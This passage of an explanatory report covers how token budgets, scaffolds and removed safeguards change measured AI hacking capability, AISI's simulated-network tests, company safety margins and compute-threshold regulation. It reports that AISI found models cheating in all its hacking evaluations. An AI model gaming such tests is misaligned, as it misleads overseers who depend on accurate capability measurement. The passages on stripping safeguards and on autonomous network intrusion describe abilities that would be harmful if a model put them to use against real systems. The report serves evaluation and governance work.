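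On tasks other than hacking, the effect of a larger budget varies widely. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
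| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets there. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger made practically no difference, which fits the earlier evidence that longer reasoning helps little with health conversations. On short hacking tasks, however, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

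Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A test with a fixed small budget therefore understates the capabilities of the newest models most, and their dangers are the least known.

### The Zero Energy test

In The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

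| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models' successes prove that they can break into this network under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI acknowledges this possibility, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

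Even a perfect success rate sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that breaks into this network every time might also break into a harder one. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

### What developers report about their own tests

According to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 (its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) places both versions of the model at "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is consistent with that rating but can't confirm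 it.

The most basic form of elicitation is to stop the model from refusing, since a refusal counts as a failure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI measured the model's highest hacking scores without the safeguards that protect the public product. The GPT-6.2 system card describes a version that refuses less often, which only approved security specialists may use. A test of the ordinary version would understate what those specialists can do with the model, and what someone who stole it could do after removing its safeguards.

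Another simple form is to allow several attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 55.9 to 68.7 percent, although the pass@k formula would give 96 percent if every task were equally hard. Its failures were evidently concentrated on tasks that it rarely or never solved, so a low score after four attempts is somewhat better evidence of inability than the formula suggests.

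In its March 2026 study, AISI found that some organizations now publish the limits they set on tokens, turns, time or cost, but not consistently. When the limits aren't published, a reader can't tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacked the ability or because the test ended too soon.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports success rates of 63 percent on easy, 30 percent on medium and 39 percent on hard challenges that involve real software and hardware. The model solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". That result is less reassuring if there were few Elite challenges, few attempts at each or a small budget. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human ratings are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

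### Can evaluators close the gap themselves?

One objection to this argument is that evaluators can use strong elicitation too. They can run the model without safeguards, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and pay for large budgets. Most outsiders can't do either of the first two, so a careful test might even show more capability than an attacker could get from the model. METR's results give this objection some support, since a good deal of extra work on GPT-4 added only 8 points.

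Evaluators have this advantage only while the developer keeps the model's parameters secret. Barnett and Thiergart note that after a theft or an open release, attackers have much the same options as evaluators, and they can keep trying for years. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they are much less certain to outdo a government with its own specialists. Such a government may not need the model if those specialists can already do the work. That changes if the model is better than they are, or if it lets them attack thousands of targets at once.

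On AISI's simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special expertise from the operator. Evaluators should include this gain because anyone can buy it, but doing so is expensive when they have to test many tasks many times. At AISI's average of about $10 for a 50-million-token run, the 2,160 attempts in the earlier example would cost over $21,000 for a single task.

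### Tests that overstate the danger

A high test score can also exaggerate what a model would do in the real world. AISI states that its simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no active defenders either. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. In effect, the test began after an attacker had gained a foothold. But the network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, so there were fewer ways in.

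Some successes may not reflect the intended ability. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An evaluator who only counts solved tasks would treat a run that succeeded by cheating as evidence of hacking skill.

A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do under the test's conditions, but not necessarily on what it can do against a defended company. Weak elicitation makes the danger look smaller, and an artificial environment makes it look larger. Nobody has measured the two errors well enough to assume that they cancel out. Better prompts and larger budgets reduce the first error, but only more realistic tests reduce the second.

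### Attackers without a checker or money

The attacker in the example had 500 attempts and could recognize a success. This is often realistic in hacking, where an attack that works gives access to the system, but it may not be elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was right. On HLE, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a real user, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, while a user who didn't know the answer would still have to choose among them. A model that is right once in 500 attempts is of little use if checking one answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

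Failed attempts on a real target can also alert its defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The attacker would succeed about half the time, instead of 99 percent of the time. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting the defenders, the attacker would succeed only 17 percent of the time. Defenders lose this protection if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the same software.

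Money is a weaker obstacle, since 500 attempts at $10 each cost $5,000. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 500 attempts would cost $42,500 with Opus and about $600 with DeepSeek, although a cheaper model may succeed less often.

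To account for both price and reliability, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time at $10 per attempt has a cost per success of $1,000. As the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success falls at first, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that have already failed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating typical costs, but it isn't a safe limit for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker may be willing to pay more.

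### Reporting a negative result

"The model failed" is useful to a reader only with enough detail to judge how hard the evaluator tried. A good report would state:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether anyone had fine-tuned it for the task
- the prompt, scaffold and tools, and how much work went into improving them
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
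- the number of attempts at each task, and the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible
- whether the model learned if its answers were right, and how the evaluator scored repeated answers
- how the test differed from a real attack, including any differences that made it easier

The report should also say whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score y at the full budget T with the score at half of it:

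$$g = \frac{y(T) - y(T/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

If the score rises from 20 to 23 percent between 25 and 50 million tokens, g is about 10, so a token budget ten times larger would add about 10 points if the trend continued. They describe the remaining growth as weak when g is below 1. A limit on turns or time can make the curve look flat even when more tokens would help, which is another reason to report every limit.

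If a model never succeeds, both scores are zero and so is g, however close the model came, so the evaluator has to measure partial progress. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Counting only complete attacks would have given both models a zero. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps.

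Finally, evaluators should state whom a negative result covers and under what conditions it stops applying. For example, a test can support the claim that an amateur with $1,000 and no access to the parameters is unlikely to succeed. That claim needs rechecking when someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer changes the model, or token prices fall enough for $1,000 to buy ten times as many attempts.

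## Safety margins and rules based on training compute

A developer may test a model only a few times, but people can use it for years, with prompts and scaffolds that appeared after the last test. A company can leave a safety margin for this by taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A government can apply rules to every model above some amount of training compute, but this fails if later techniques can make models trained with far less compute perform like models well above the threshold. Both approaches require an estimate of how much all the available techniques could improve a model when combined.

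### Do separate gains multiply?

If one technique has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 and another has a CEG of 4, it is tempting to conclude that both together are worth 20. With a straight baseline curve, where a gain of Δ points has a CEG of 10^(Δ/b), multiplying two CEGs means adding the points:

$$10^{\Delta_1/b} \times 10^{\Delta_2/b} = 10^{(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/b}$$

The point gains from two techniques often can't be added together, because both techniques can fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 problems, 30 of them because of arithmetic slips. A calculator fixes all 30 slips. Chain of thought fixes 20 of them and 10 other mistakes. Each technique alone adds 30 points, but together they add only 40. If plain models gain 20 points from each tenfold increase in training compute, each technique has a CEG of about 32. Multiplying the two CEGs gives about 1,000, but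 the true combined gain is 100.

One technique can also make another more effective, and then multiplying their separate gains underestimates the combined gain. For example, a model without reinforcement learning may gain little from a budget of 50,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning may add little to a model that has to answer immediately, but the two together can improve a model a great deal.

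To find out which happens, a researcher needs four scores for the same model: with neither technique, with each one alone, and with both. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the overlap changes with scale. Davidson and colleagues found too little data of this kind. The closest controlled evidence comes from the training methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Multiplying the methods' individual gains gave nearly three times the gain measured when they were combined.

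Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques that trade training compute for inference compute could save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of training compute when answers are hard to check. This was a judgment, as they had not measured the combinations. The range is also wide, with an upper limit anywhere from a 100-fold to a 1,000-fold saving.

### Forecasting gains after the test

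In 2024, two forecasters working with SaferAI, which develops ways to measure AI risk, tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They built on the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which had listed individual gains. They were mainly concerned about openly released or stolen models, because outsiders can keep applying new techniques to them.

The forecasters got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They admitted that much of the work was guesswork and published it mainly to get comments before running experiments. They most wanted to know how well techniques combine. They also doubted whether a CEG for an average task was the right quantity to forecast and proposed measuring performance directly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

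If new techniques multiply a model's effective training compute by g each year, a safety margin has to cover a factor of g^t to last t years. With Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, that factor is 9 for two years and 243 for five, and a margin of 6× would last about 20 months. The same margin would last more than four years if g were 1.5, and only about nine months if g were 10.

The 3× figure probably overstates how much an old model can gain, since some of each year's improvement comes from training that outsiders can't easily repeat. The gains may also stop at some point. But once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model when the margin runs out, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

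### Effective compute

Companies have usually stated their margins in effective compute, the amount of training compute that would have produced the same performance with some earlier set of methods. If a model takes C operations to train and the new methods are m times as efficient as the old ones, then

$$C_{\text{effective}} = m \times C$$

In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company uses three times as much compute as before and methods that are three times as efficient, so its effective compute is nine times as large. When the efficiency multiplier, m, covers improvements made after the main training run, it is a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and has the weaknesses of any other CEG.

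One weakness is that the multiplier m can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that measured the gain at the smaller scale and applied it to a training run at the larger scale would underestimate the run's effective compute by a factor of 3.6.

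The result also depends on what the company measures. A company that tracked effective compute through pretraining loss alone would have seen no reason to test o1, because o1's pretraining loss was nearly the same as GPT-4o's.

### Margins in company policies

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It would design the tests to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level.

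The 6× margin is large enough if progress is steady. Training can contribute a factor of 4 between two tests, which leaves 6/4, or 1.5×, for everything else. At 3× a year, new techniques contribute about 1.3× in three months, for a total of 5.3×. But a single new technique with a CEG of 5 arriving between tests would bring the total to 20×, which exceeds the margin. The survey by Davidson and colleagues found many gains of that size, although mostly on benchmarks that suited the technique.

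Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The last column of the table shows how far a model could improve between tests if new techniques provide a 3× gain each year.

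| Policy | Increase in effective compute that leads to a test | Longest time between tests | Possible growth between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 5.3× |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | Not fixed | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months | 7.9× |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months | 6.9× |

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the factor of 4 but doubled the time limit. It measured post-training improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to estimate their effect. The May 2025 version has the same structure, in which a preliminary assessment determines whether a model needs a comprehensive one. Instead of applying a fixed 6×, the company had to judge whether a model was likely to become dangerous without surprising advances in widely available techniques. This test covers thieves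 and customers who fine-tune the model, but it depends on what Anthropic's staff would find surprising.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave up their fixed multiples in 2025. OpenAI's revised policy applies to each new frontier model it plans to release and to large changes in how people can use an existing one. Google DeepMind's policy uses an alert threshold, a test result that a model should reach before it gains the dangerous capability. This serves the same purpose as Anthropic's original margin, but without a fixed multiple.

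Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The version 3 policies separate what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. None of the policy's four capability thresholds has a fixed margin in effective compute. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It also publishes Risk Reports on its models and their safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says these reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

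The policy still uses effective compute to define "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This threshold requires progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI systems do much of the research. In the earlier example, normal progress is 9× a year, so twice that rate is 9², or 81×, a year. Faster progress would also use up every safety margin sooner. A margin of 6× lasts nearly ten months at 9× a year and less than five months at 81×.

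Anthropic may already be in that situation. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra concludes from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company has already met it. If a company in that situation tests on a fixed schedule, its models can improve much more between tests than the policy's designers intended.

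### Rules that start from training compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need oversight. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and a single threshold separates a few large models from thousands of small ones. This approach assumes that the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence |
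|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| US executive order under President Biden, no longer in force | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, along with a revenue threshold | Transparency duties for companies |
| MIRI's proposed international agreement | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI's proposed international agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban on the training run |

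MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, also proposes a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The other rules don't have a separate limit for post-training, though its compute can count towards the total.

### Could a small model with more inference pass for a large one?

In February 2025, Ord argued that inference scaling threatened to break this approach. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds, even if 10,000 times the usual inference compute raised its performance to that of a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research agent, which uses o3 to search the web and write reports, might be a real example, outperforming a system pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP although OpenAI had used less.

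Someone with only a few important tasks needs little extra compute compared with what training took. By the formulas used earlier, a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If each answer uses 10,000 times as much compute, a thousand answers take 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2 percent of the training compute, and a million take nearly twice the training compute. So an attacker with a short list of targets can use this method long before a company could offer it to the public.

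Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025) is more moderate, describing thresholds as complicated rather than broken and giving reasons to keep them. Models above the threshold also benefit from extra inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of training. Inference scaling also often reaches a plateau that more compute can't overcome without new research.

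Ruiloba Portilla examined those plateaus during a fellowship at MIRI and concluded that training-compute thresholds remain viable. If scores keep leveling off as they have so far, a model's training compute limits the score it can reach, however much inference compute it uses. Ruiloba Portilla still advises regulators to allow for the jump in scores that inference compute can bring.

How large that jump can be is the crux of the dispute. Suppose models become dangerous at the level that a plain model reaches with 10²⁶ FLOP, and other people can add a gain of at most G. A safe threshold is then

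$$\frac{10^{26}}{G}$$

If G is 10, the threshold should be 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the EU. If G is 1,000, the top of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for combinations, it should be 10²³ FLOP. That is less compute than GPT-3's training took in 2020, and a threshold that low would cover many harmless models.

The evidence for a small G is weakest for hacking, where it is most needed. Ruiloba Portilla's data come from single runs on tests of science, math and similar work, and a plateau on a multiple-choice science exam is little evidence of how far an attacker can get. In AISI's short hacking tasks, models were still improving at the largest token budget. Success at hacking is also easy to check, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected much larger savings on tasks with that property.

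### Frontier models under the threshold

Better training methods are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, according to the passage that backslashN quotes. Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI can do. A rule based only on whether each model passed 10²⁶ FLOP would have exempted most of Anthropic's new models.

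Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so omitted post-training compute doesn't explain it. It also doesn't depend on users adding inference compute later. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, discussed the implications for regulation in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

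Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a fixed threshold can quickly go out of date. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ after about 15 months. To keep covering the same capabilities, a regulator would have to lower the threshold just as fast, which would bring in more and more ordinary developers.

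Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could impose costs on smaller developers and favor better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said the proposed threshold was about 100 times lower than the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. He made these comments four days before Anthropic's disclosure, which puts most of its models below the threshold or within a factor of ten of it. IT之家 also reports McCandlish's view that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

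The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret project would need fewer chips to train one. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN suspects that unmonitored compute may already be enough to be dangerous.

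Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that later methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov bases this guess on prices and hardware, and Anthropic hasn't published the figure. Even if the guess is right, the same capability may take much less compute in another year.

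### Using inference compute during training

Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data for new models, by training each generation on the results of the previous one's long reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, made large gains this way. It played against itself using a search through possible moves, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search chose. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with little more than 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. As Ord notes, nobody has shown that the method works as well for language models, which may plateau early or improve only in fields such as math.

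Ruiloba Portilla's data show that the conditions for trying it are in place. Models have been shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the compute-optimal size, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on one general index has been falling by a median of 73× a year. That rate is very uncertain, since averaging another way and leaving out the group that includes the expensive o1 gives 27×. The data can't show whether any company is running such a cycle.

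A threshold can in principle cover this use of inference. Ord reads the EU AI Act as counting inference during training towards its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But the Act's duties apply only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without outside oversight.

### What the alternatives would require

The smallest change would be to add a condition to the existing thresholds. Ord suggests covering every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as any above 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training prepares it to use a lot of inference compute. Regulators would have to define that kind of post-training, and because reasoning training is now common, the rule might in effect cover every model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting inference compute itself would be harder because, as Ord observes, the present rules treat models as dangerous objects, while the amount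 of inference compute depends on how each person uses the model.

Rules based on capability tests would address the danger more directly. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the code of practice for its AI Act requires developers to account for inference compute. Ord believes that SB 53 doesn't allow such a change. Evaluators would need large token budgets, good scaffolds and versions of the models without safeguards, and even then a failed test would give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The tests are also getting harder to build, as METR staff report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Training compute is still a convenient first filter for deciding which models to test.

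Monitoring how people use a model would reveal what a test had missed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see when a customer uses 50 million tokens on one hacking task, and can investigate or stop the task. To do this, the company needs to know who its customers are and keep records of what they do. Monitoring doesn't work for stolen or openly released models, which people can run on their own chips. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many data centers, so governments would find it harder to track.

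Governments could also regulate companies instead of models. They could select companies by revenue or research spending and require them to disclose their most capable systems, including those used only internally. SB 53 partly takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes a system in which companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It recommends stronger evaluation organizations in California and enough information about serious incidents to make such checks possible. Regulating companies doesn't require converting between inference and training compute, but it could miss a small company or a thief with a capable model.

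Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would account for better pretraining methods, which a limit on compute does not. But companies would need a shared way to measure loss, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The agreement would therefore need other measurements to detect an improvement like the one from GPT-4o to o1.

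In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit all the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that take very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for most research on training methods, where experiments need many chips, but less so for prompts and scaffolds, because many techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and some took none.
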